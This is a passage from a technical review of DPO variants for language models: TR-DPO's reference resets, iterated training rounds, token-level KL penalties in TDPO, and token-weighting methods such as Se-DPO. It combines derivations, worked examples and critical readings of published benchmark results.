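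The argument is incomplete. The factor σ(s) is also the pair's weight in the gradient, so a pair with a flat loss hardly moves the policy in either direction. Flatness should slow the fall in the chosen response's probability as well as hinder its recovery. After a reset, the pair again pushes the policy to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen while both probabilities fall. The mathematics shows that a reset restarts learning on a pair, but not that this learning makes better text more likely.

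They tested the idea on the small tree that Rafailov and colleagues had used to study overoptimization, where a network imitates three paths and then trains on a single pair. On average over 100 random seeds, DPO again moved probability to paths outside the pair. TR-DPO, with α = 0.6 or τ = 8, made those paths less likely and the chosen path more likely.

This supports the predicted outcome more than the proposed cause. One of the seven paths counted as outside the data was the third path that the network had imitated, so lowering its probability isn't obviously an improvement. The experiment also didn't include a DPO run with a smaller β for comparison, although Gorbatovski and colleagues note that a smaller β keeps σ(s) near 0.5 too. KTO, a related loss that scores responses one at a time, showed no overoptimization in the tree with or without reference updates, yet updating its reference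 often helped on real tasks.

### Results with Llama 3 and Pythia

The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B, trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback with α = 0.8 or τ = 32. The base model first went through supervised fine-tuning, while the instruction-tuned model trained on pairs of its own answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent:

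| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. Their own base-model runs provide a rough check on the DPO score. With the weakest soft updates, α = 0.1 and 0.2, TR-DPO scored 17.2% and 16.8%, close to the 18.2% reported for DPO. They chose α and τ by AlpacaEval 2 score, which probably inflates TR-DPO's results on that benchmark, but the base model also improved on Arena-Hard. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, all three base-model policies averaged about 71%.

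For the base model, the score depended strongly on how often the reference changed. An epoch has about 478 updates in batches of 128:

| τ | Resets in the epoch | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No resets (DPO) | 0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 |

Below 16, training became unstable.

Results with Pythia models were mixed. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's answers with DPO's on 500 test prompts, at β = 0.05 with α = 0.6 or τ = 512. These are TR-DPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points:

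| Model | HH, soft | HH, hard | TL;DR, soft | TL;DR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| Pythia 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

TR-DPO did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. Each difference has a standard error of about four points, so only the two largest gains stand out from the noise.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model's lead of 8.4 points is hard to attribute to the new reference. By the published settings, an epoch on TL;DR has about 573 updates, so a reset at update 512 leaves only 61. The learning rate has almost decayed to zero by then, so those updates account for little more than 1% of the learning rate summed over the epoch. Either the paper counts steps differently, or the lead has some other cause.

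Frequent resets hurt performance on HH. With a reset interval of τ = 64, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won 29.6% of comparisons with DPO and lost 51.0%. The best interval therefore depends on the data and the model, as the best β does.

### K rounds at β and one round at β/K

The similarity to β has a mathematical basis, which extends the two-run calculation for Pre-DPO to any number of rounds. Suppose that training runs in K full rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, uses it as the reference, fits the same reward r and reaches the optimum. Every round then contributes another factor of exp( r/β ), so with π₀ for the SFT model, the final policy is

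π_K ∝ π₀ · exp( K · r/β )

A single round from π₀ with the coefficient β/K has the same exponent, since r/(β/K) = K · r/β, so the two procedures end at the same policy. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive this result for training with rewards that a program can check, in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents still add up, as they do in the reinforcement learning updates that *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes.

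Take two responses that are equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1:

| Round | Probability of the better response | Reverse KL from the round's reference | Reverse KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 |

One round at β = 1/3 would also give 0.953 and 0.502. The policy moves less in each round than in the one before, but its distance from the SFT model keeps growing and ends at more than twice the sum of the distances moved in the three rounds.

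### Whether a smaller beta would do the same

Gorbatovski and colleagues say that lowering β in ordinary DPO isn't enough to match TR-DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with several values of β and measured each policy's KL from the SFT model on the test set. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL the methods scored about the same. DPO's ratings began to fall at a lower KL than TR-DPO's, which reached a higher peak. TR-DPO's answers were also generally shorter at comparable KL, so length doesn't explain its higher ratings.

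DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL, which agrees closely with the formula. An epoch on HH has about 1,256 updates, so τ = 512 divides it into three rounds, the last one incomplete, and 0.03 divided by 3 is 0.01. The match is partly luck, because real rounds don't reach the optimum and the soft update was compared at the same β.

But the two methods did not end at the same policy. TR-DPO had clearly better ratings, and it gave both the chosen and the rejected responses higher probabilities than DPO did. If each round were solved exactly, the policies would be the same, so the difference must come from how real training departs from that ideal. In a single epoch, for example, each round trains on different pairs. The weights on the pairs also change differently during training. If the margin on similar pairs rises steadily to 100, DPO at β = 0.01 lowers their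 weight once, from 0.50 to 0.27. TR-DPO with β = 0.03 and resets at margins of 33 and 67 lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.27 three times.

The experiment therefore supports the claim for this model at a learning rate of 10^−6. It doesn't show that DPO with a small β and a better learning rate would still fall short. There is more reason to doubt the claim for Llama, because the copied baseline had no new search over β. On the same dataset, the earlier sweep with tuned learning rates reached 26.8% with ordinary DPO on Llama 3.1 8B at β = 0.003, within a point of TR-DPO's 27.7%. The sweep's SFT model started at 10.3%, so the comparison isn't exact.

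### The dispute over quality at equal KL

Lee and colleagues tested TR-DPO against DPO and ε-DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* and reached a less favorable verdict. The two experiments used the same family of dialogues but differed in most other respects:

| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 2.8B | Gemma 2 2B |
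| Soft update | α = 0.6 | α = 0.6 |
| Hard update | τ = 512 | τ = 128 |
| Learning rate | 10^−6 | 10^−6 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | PairRM |
| Measure of quality | Ratings on 150 provocative prompts | Win rate against the chosen responses |
| Main comparison at equal KL | TR-DPO better than DPO | ε-DPO better than TR-DPO |

The last row shows that the findings don't strictly contradict each other, because TR-DPO could be better than DPO and still worse than ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues also report that TR-DPO had a higher KL than DPO. The derivation predicts a higher KL at the same β, and this is a sign of inefficiency only if quality doesn't rise with it.

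The choice of τ matters too. Lee and colleagues ran the hard update with τ = 128, which had already shown no gain over DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' own test on HH, with 39.8% wins and 40.0% losses. A poor setting can't explain the soft update's result, because both teams used α = 0.6.

The direction of KL is uncertain in both experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues define the forward KL when they explain overoptimization, but don't state which direction they plotted against the ratings. Lee and colleagues specify the forward KL in a separate analysis of Llama 3, but refer to "KL divergence" in the HH comparison without giving its direction. The ranking of methods could depend on which direction each team used.

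Gorbatovski and colleagues may have measured reverse KL. Their SFT model learned to write text like the chosen responses, so two policies with equal forward KL should give those responses similar probabilities, but the matched DPO and TR-DPO policies gave them different ones.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 43.5% and 42.8% for TR-DPO. Without the length correction, TR-DPO is ahead, with 46.8% and 47.2% compared with 44.9% for ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues copied the TR-DPO scores and reported no KL for them, so these figures can't settle the question. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for each of the three methods, include DPO at β/K, and plot one judge's scores against both directions of KL from the SFT model.

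### Resetting the reference between rounds

Many developers run DPO in rounds, each on new pairs written by the current policy, and often reset the reference to the latest policy before the next round. The usual reason is that an old reference would hold the policy back as the training pairs get harder, as *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues for models that describe images.

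*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a choice of objective. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, every round optimizes the reward under the same KL penalty. If the reference is instead reset to the latest policy after each round, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves within a round, and training as a whole optimizes the reward without a penalty. In the paper's math experiments, resetting gave better results on problems like those in training, but the answers quickly became less varied.

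*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that exact rounds with resets approach the optimal policy π_opt steadily:

KL( π_opt ‖ π_{k+1} ) ≤ KL( π_opt ‖ π_k ) − KL( π_{k+1} ‖ π_k )

This is reassuring only if the reward is right. In the earlier example, the odd continuation has a reference probability of 0.01, and a faulty reward scores it 1 point above the only alternative. One round at β = 1 raises its probability to 2.7%. If the error persists, three rounds raise it to 17% and ten rounds to 99.6%, the same as a single round at β = 0.1.

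Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the effect of wrong labels over three rounds. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the helpfulness part of HH with β = 0.1, used a reward model to label new pairs after each round, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of them. Their alternative method uses a weighted average of all the policies so far as the next reference. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with the SFT model's, and these are the win rates in percent:

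| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without swapped labels, resetting the reference did no visible harm. With 10% of labels swapped, the decline in round 3 was small for a test on 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from UltraFeedback the win rate fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass from one reference to the next. They report no three-round run with the SFT model as a fixed reference, so noisy labels or longer training could also have caused it. The averaged reference helped even without noise, which suggests that it does more than filter out labelling errors.

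Drift can also happen when the labels consistently favor one trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a mild tendency such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When every round started from the latest model and used it as the reference, the optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly. Misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. In the optimism runs, coherence collapsed at three settings, all with a β of 0.025 or 0.05 and at least 120 pairs per round.

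The traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model and used it as the reference. Even with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, the score rose only slightly and stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues changed the starting model and the reference together, so it's unclear from their experiment which change prevented the drift. A run that started from the latest model but kept the original as its reference would separate the two effects.

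*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied reinforcement learning with a reward model, also found that restarting from the base policy in every round was the most robust option. However, restarting left the policy less room to improve, and gains leveled off after about three rounds.

### What still ties the policy to its starting point

After a hard update, the SFT model no longer appears in the DPO loss. A fixed reference slows the policy's drift from the SFT model, because the gradient on a pair fades as its margin over the SFT model grows. A hard update removes this effect. The policy still starts from the SFT model's weights, and the learning rate, the number of updates and the data still limit how far it can move. These limits may be enough in a one-epoch TR-DPO run, but they don't bound the total distance if training continues round after round.

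Some methods keep a direct link between the updated reference and the original model. For image generators, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lets the reference change but keeps it within a set divergence of the original. Fu and Xue's averaged reference retains some influence from earlier policies, though how much depends on the learned weights.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) checks every 100 steps whether the policy's estimated KL from the reference exceeds a threshold, and if so copies the policy into the reference. Each copy resets this KL to zero, so the threshold does not limit how far the policy can drift from the original SFT model over the whole run. The estimate also comes from recent training batches, so it measures the real KL only if the policy wrote those responses. With any moving reference,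 developers need to sample from the policy and measure its KL from the original SFT model.

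## TDPO: penalizing KL divergence token by token

Changing the reference model still leaves DPO without a KL term in its loss. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO; Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds one. It calculates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at every token of the chosen and rejected responses and uses it to correct the margin. This can restrain the policy on text like the rejected responses, but it doesn't limit the divergence on text the policy writes itself. Later comparisons with DPO have had mixed results.

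### How changes at single tokens cancel

Because DPO adds up the log ratios of a response's tokens, a large rise at one token can hide an equally large fall at another. Suppose a response has two tokens, and at each position the model can write only that token or one alternative:

| | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log ratio | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.83 |
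| Second token | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Whole response | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 2.63 |

The response is as likely as before, so it contributes nothing to the margin, although the policy now behaves very differently at both positions. The KL values can't cancel, because KL is never negative. Zeng and colleagues call their sum the sequential KL:

S(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(·|x, y_<t) )

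Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one in the response. The sequential KL therefore reflects the extreme token changes that Liu and colleagues found at small β, which a response-level constraint can miss.

### From a per-token objective to the loss

Zeng and colleagues start with an objective for a single next token z. It follows a prefix s, which consists of the prompt and the response so far:

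E[ A(s, z) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

The average is over tokens that the policy would write after s. A(s, z), the advantage of z, is the expected reward if the policy writes z and the reference model finishes the response, minus the expected reward if the reference model chooses the next token too. β is the same at every position, an assumption that *Se-DPO* (2026) drops.

The best policy has the same form as in DPO, with Q(s, z) for the expected reward after writing z:

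π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · exp( Q(s, z)/β ) / Z(s)

But Z now depends on the prefix. The chosen and rejected responses have different prefixes once their texts diverge, so Z doesn't cancel between them. Zeng and colleagues instead remove it within each prefix. The advantage is Q minus its average over the reference model's next tokens, and β log Z(s) is the same for all of those tokens, so the subtraction eliminates it:

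A(s, z) = β log( π*(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

This subtraction is also where the forward KL comes from. The objective penalizes reverse KL, but the loss computes forward KL.

The advantages along a response add up to its total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting these sums into the Bradley–Terry model gives the first version of the loss, TDPO1:

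L = −log σ( β [ Δ − (S_l − S_w) ] )

S_w and S_l are the sequential KLs on the chosen and the rejected response.

### TDPO1 and TDPO2

Minimizing the TDPO1 loss pushes S_l down but S_w up, so it encourages the policy to move away from the reference model on chosen responses. Zeng and colleagues considered this bad for stability. Their second version, TDPO2, treats S_w as a constant when it calculates the gradient, and gives the correction a weight α:

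L = −log σ( β [ Δ − α( S_l − sg(S_w) ) ] )

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. Take a pair with Δ = 20, S_w = 10 and S_l = 30, at β = 0.1 and α = 0.5:

| Method | Value inside σ | Loss | Sigmoid weight | Direct effect on sequential KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | none |
| TDPO1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | lowers S_l, raises S_w |
| TDPO2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | lowers S_l |

Both versions of TDPO give this pair more weight than DPO does because its rejected response has the larger KL. The same sigmoid weight multiplies the KL part of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks as the policy learns the pair. In hybrid preference optimization, the KL penalty has a fixed weight.

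Forward KL mainly penalizes lowering the probability of tokens that are likely under the reference model. Suppose the policy lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token in a rejected response from 0.9 to 0.12, and the other tokens keep their relative shares. This adds 2.0 to the margin and 1.6 to S_l, so with α = 0.5, TDPO2 subtracts 0.8 from that gain. If the token's probability starts at 0.01 and falls by the same factor, S_l rises by only 0.01.

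### The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues first repeated the film-review task with GPT-2-large. They set β to 0.1 for DPO, which was also their default for TDPO. At the same sequential KL divergence, both versions of TDPO reached a higher sentiment reward than DPO, and TDPO2 reached the highest. Zeng and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because larger values, up to 5, made the reward harder to improve.

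Under DPO, the sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO2 kept the two closer together, and TDPO1 was less effective at this. This shows that the added term works on the dataset's responses, which is expected because TDPO2 trains for a lower S_l. A DPO run with a larger β might also have had a lower KL. The captions define the KL in the forward direction, but an appendix has separate forward-KL graphs, so it is unclear which direction the main graphs show.

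The second experiment trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues. It included f-DPO, a variant of DPO derived from a forward KL penalty:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

Zeng and colleagues used 25 samples to measure entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. They describe accuracy only as that of the generated responses relative to the chosen ones, so it's unclear exactly how they calculated it. With GPT-4 as the judge and a sampling temperature of 0.75, DPO and both versions of TDPO each won at least half of their comparisons with the chosen responses. TDPO2 also did best on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but its 80 questions are too few to separate similar models reliably.

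### Control on the data, not on the policy's own text

TDPO calculates its KL terms only at prefixes from the training responses. In a public dataset, those responses often come from neither the policy nor the reference model, so the terms don't measure the realized KL. If the policy starts an answer with a sentence that no training response contains, the loss places no direct limit on what comes next.

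Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also adopt this choice of prefixes in *TGDPO* and describe it as a relaxation. In the original reinforcement learning problem, the policy generates the prefixes, so their distribution changes whenever the policy does, which makes the problem hard to solve directly.

TDPO1 also fails to penalize KL divergence at positions where the two responses have the same prefix, because their KL terms there are equal and cancel in S_l − S_w. If the answers A, B and C in the three-response example are single tokens, the only prefix is the prompt, so TDPO1 is identical to DPO and can't rule out the policy that nearly always answers C. TDPO2 has the same loss value as DPO in this case, but its gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

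Unlike DPO's loss, TDPO2's added term penalizes changes to the whole next-token distribution at each prefix of a rejected response, including changes to the probabilities of tokens that appear in neither response. Only a measurement on the policy's own answers can show whether this also limits changes on other text.

In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) made that measurement on the film reviews. One of them, Jun Wang, had also worked on TDPO. They trained each method with many values of β, from 0.01 to 20, sampled answers from the policies every 100 steps, and plotted reward against the KL of whole responses. TDPO1 reached higher rewards than DPO at moderate KL, which agrees with the original result. TDPO2 did not improve on TDPO1; its runs reached slightly higher KL without earning more reward, although its extra restraint was supposed to control KL better.

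### Later comparisons with DPO

Christopoulou and colleagues also compared the methods on other tasks. They trained Pythia 1.4B on the HH dialogues and tested it on general benchmarks. They trained StarCoder-1B, a small code model, on pairs of programs that passed and failed their tests, and measured how often a single attempt solved a problem. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
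|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, average | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.2 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 17.8 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 19.9 |

TDPO1 performed nearly the same as DPO on all three, and TDPO2 performed worse. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that restricting divergence doesn't guarantee higher rewards or better task performance, and can hinder both when the preference is complex. Their method learns how much weight to give each token.

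*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared TDPO with DPO on two larger models and found opposite results. On Llama 3 8B, TDPO averaged 67.9 over six benchmarks and DPO 66.2, with TDPO ahead on every one. On Mistral 7B, TDPO averaged 58.4 and DPO 59.3. This deficit comes entirely from grade-school mathematics, where TDPO scored 28.7% and DPO 34.9%. Zhu and colleagues found the two methods very close on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

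The gain in diversity did not clearly reappear either. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled answers to 100 UltraFeedback prompts, they found that TDPO, like DPO, produced more predictable and more similar answers than the SFT model. All three teams were presenting competing methods, so they had little reason to tune TDPO carefully. But a poor choice of β is a less likely explanation for TDPO2's weak results in *SparsePO*, at least on the film reviews, where the team tried many values.

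### Memory and computation

TDPO needs no sampling and no extra passes through either model, because DPO already runs both models on both responses. It does need more memory, because it handles the full vocabulary at every position. For a 1,000-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000, one table of probabilities has 128 million entries and takes about 0.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The code in Zeng and colleagues' appendix creates three such tables per response, or about 3 gigabytes for a pair. Processing the positions in smaller groups would reduce peak memory use.

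Computing the reference model's output before training, as the Tulu 3 team did, also becomes impractical with TDPO. DPO needs only one stored number per response. For 64,000 pairs of 300-token responses, TDPO would need roughly 10 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so the reference model usually has to stay in memory. Nguyen and colleagues' own method estimates the KL from samples instead of calculating it exactly.

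### CHiP's version of the penalty

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, brought sequential KL to models that describe images, to reduce hallucinations (descriptions of things the image doesn't show). Their loss combines DPO on whole responses with a comparison of images, extra weight on the text segments that differ between the two responses, and a token-level term:

0.1 · [ sg(βS_w) − βS_l ]

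This looks like TDPO2's correction, but Fu and colleagues add it outside the log-sigmoid, where minimizing the loss makes S_l larger. The published formula therefore pushes the policy away from the reference model on rejected responses, which is the opposite of what TDPO2 does. This push doesn't fade as the policy learns the pair. The code may use a different sign.

LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, hallucinated objects in 4.9% of responses with the full method, 6.1% without the token-level term, and 11.0% with ordinary DPO. The test has 300 items, so a rate near 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 1.2-point difference from the token-level term is within sampling error. Adding the term to a version without the segment weighting lowered the rate by a similar amount, from 9.8% to 8.6%. If the term does help and the published sign is correct, it helps by increasing divergence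 on hallucinated text.

### Autoregressive DPO

Another way to stop token changes from cancelling is to compare the responses piece by piece. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, move the sum in the DPO loss outside the log-sigmoid:

L = −Σ_i log σ( βδ_i )

Here δ_i is the log ratio of the chosen response's i-th piece minus that of the rejected response's i-th piece. A piece can be a single token or a longer segment, and with one piece per response the method is ordinary DPO. Suppose there are two pieces, with δ₁ = 5 and δ₂ = −5, and β = 1. DPO's loss is 0.693, the same as before training. The new loss is 5.01, up from 1.39 before training, because the gain on the first piece no longer offsets the drop on the second.

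This loss contains no KL term. If the log-probabilities of both i-th pieces fall by 5, δ_i is still 0, and tokens outside the two responses don't enter the loss at all. The pairing is also somewhat arbitrary, because the tenth token of one response usually has a different role from the tenth token of the other. (The code in the TDPO paper's appendix leaves out the sum over positions, so run as printed it would also compare the responses position by position, contrary to the paper's formula.)

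Oi and colleagues divided each response into 256 pieces and trained four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The new loss outperformed DPO on all four, by 1.1 to 3.7 points. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and 128 pieces, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.8%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. The SimPO paper reports the same DPO score, so Oi and colleagues may have copied it from there. Training took at most 5.7% longer than with DPO.

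The mathematics comparison has a problem with β. If the total margin Δ is spread evenly over m pieces, the new loss becomes

L = −m · log σ( (β/m) · Δ )

If margins were evenly spread, this loss would be DPO with a coefficient of β/m, multiplied by a constant that AdamW largely cancels. At β = 1 and m = 256, the equivalent β is about 0.004. Oi and colleagues tested ordinary DPO only at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the earlier sweep with tuned learning rates found 0.05 to 0.1 best for mathematics. Real margins are uneven, so the two losses differ, but part of the gain may still come from a smaller effective β. A DPO run at β between 0.004 and 0.1 would test this.

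Nguyen and colleagues also compare responses token by token, but they keep a KL correction. At each position they subtract the difference between the two prefixes' forward KLs, which is TDPO1's correction applied to one token at a time. Without this correction, their method's average on Llama 3 8B fell from 70.5 to 68.4, still slightly above TDPO's 67.9. Comparing tokens separately and correcting for the prefixes both seem to have helped in that experiment, but neither result shows that the policy stayed closer to its reference model.

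## Se-DPO and other methods that weight tokens differently

TDPO uses the same β at every token. *Se-DPO*, a method from August 2026, gives each position its own coefficient, which changes throughout training. Other methods weight tokens by estimated reward, by attention or by how well their gradients agree. Such weights mainly determine how much each token contributes to an update. The methods' developers often describe them as finer control over KL divergence, but none of the papers measured how the weights affect KL divergence at individual tokens.

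### A coefficient for each position

Zhao, Wang and Wu, who developed Se-DPO, start from an objective that penalizes each position separately:

E[ Σ_t ( r_t − β_t ℓ_t ) ]

Here r_t is the reward of token t, ℓ_t is the log ratio of its policy and reference probabilities, and β_t is the penalty weight at that position. Solving for one position at a time gives a formula like DPO's, with s_t for the prompt and the response before token t:

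π*(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) · exp( r_t/β_t ) / Z_t

A smaller β_t lets the policy move further from the reference model. If a token is worth 0.2 more than its only alternative, the best policy multiplies the token's odds by 2.7 at β_t = 0.2 and by 148 at β_t = 0.04.

Zhao, Wang and Wu then define the token's credit as c_t = β/β_t, where β is the overall coefficient, and multiply each log ratio by its credit:

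L = −log σ( β [ Σ_t c_t ℓ_t (chosen) − Σ_t c_t ℓ_t (rejected) ] )

This is ordinary DPO when every credit is 1. A token with a smaller β_t has a larger credit, so it counts more in the loss.

However, this loss doesn't follow from the formula for π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives r_t = β_t ℓ_t + β_t log Z_t, so the log ratio's weight should be β_t, which is β divided by the credit. The loss instead multiplies β by the credit, so it gives the most weight to the tokens that would get the least under the derivation.

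The loss also leaves out the terms β_t log Z_t. As in TDPO's derivation, Z_t depends on the prefix, so these terms generally don't cancel between the two responses. Suppose that at one position in the chosen response, the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β_t is 0.5. Then Z_t is 4.19 and the missing term is 0.72. If every token at the matching position in the rejected response has a reward of 0, the term there is 0, and the reward gap in the loss is off by 0.72.

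Zhao, Wang and Wu acknowledge that their loss is an approximation for this reason. They point out that the error can't grow through ever larger credits, because the credits are bounded and average 1 within each response. But these limits don't guarantee that the error is small.

### Four tokens with equal and unequal credits

Take a chosen response of four tokens with β = 0.1, and let the rejected response add a fixed 0.4 to the value inside σ. The policy has changed mainly the third token. The last three columns give each token's update weight, which is β times its credit times the sigmoid factor:

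| Token | Log ratio | Credit c_t | β_t | Equal credits | Unequal credits | Weights of 1/c_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.0065 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.0065 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.0065 | 0.069 |
| Value inside σ | | | | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Loss | | | | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.424 |

The unequal credits cut the loss by more than half, although the policy hasn't changed. All four tokens share one sigmoid factor, which drops from 0.27 to 0.13. The third token's update weight therefore rises by only 21%, while the other tokens' weights fall by 76%. The third token gets the smallest update in the last column, which uses the weights that the derivation implies.

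### How Se-DPO sets the credits

The rule for credits comes from a separate argument about noise. Suppose each token's implicit reward is its true reward r_t plus independent noise with variance v_t. Zhao, Wang and Wu look for the credits that minimize the variance of the weighted sum while holding Σ c_t|r_t| constant. The solution is

c_t ∝ |r_t| / v_t

so a token gets more credit if its reward is large and reliable.

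Neither quantity is known during training, so the method approximates the size of the reward by the size of the current implicit reward, β|ℓ_t|, and the noise by the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. In a small run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. Dividing the reward size by the entropy would give huge credits wherever the entropy is close to zero, so a network with 16 hidden units learns to turn the two numbers into a credit.

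All credits stay at 1 for the first 4% of training, when the log ratios are still close to zero. After that, the method recalculates them for every batch. The preference loss trains the network along with the policy, so the network learns credits that lower that loss, which may not be the ones that minimize variance. The credits also change a good deal during training. In one run, only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by credit early in training were still in that group at the end.

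On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the model's own answers ranked by ArmoRM, Se-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 47.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2% for DPO, and scored 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.2%. But it scored 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while DPO scored 8.2. In a similar run with PairRM's rankings, Se-DPO scored below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Se-DPO took 6.9% longer than DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

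The main ablation freezes the credits at the end of the warm-up. With frozen credits, the uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.2%, compared with 40.8% for DPO and 50.6% for the full method. Zhao, Wang and Wu conclude that credits have to evolve with the policy. But the credits were frozen when the log ratios were still tiny and the network had apparently had no training. A fairer test of fixed credits would take them from a finished run and use them to train again from the start.

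The length of the warm-up also had a surprisingly large effect. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the Arena-Hard score was 28.8% with the usual 4% warm-up, but 22.1% with no warm-up and 22.8% with a 20% warm-up, both slightly below DPO's 23.2%. There is no obvious reason why removing the warm-up and lengthening it would both eliminate the gain, so the 4% result may be partly due to chance.

### Rewards, attention and gradients as sources of weights

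An earlier method estimates each token's reward by comparing two opposed models. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, train one model π⁺ with DPO and another, π⁻, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The weight of a token is

w_t = exp( μ · log( π⁺(y_t|s_t) / π⁻(y_t|s_t) ) )

with μ = 1 in chosen responses and −1 in rejected ones. The log ratio is limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Tokens that π⁺ favors thus count up to 4.5 times in a chosen response and as little as 0.22 times in a rejected one. The loss also contains TDPO's KL correction, with the same weights.

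*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttentionPO, which weights tokens without any extra models. It prompts the starting model to say which of the two responses is better, and weights each token by the attention it receives from the model's one-word verdict. The weights are averaged over both orders of the responses and scaled to average 1. In the chosen responses for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the top token typically had about 30 times the average weight.

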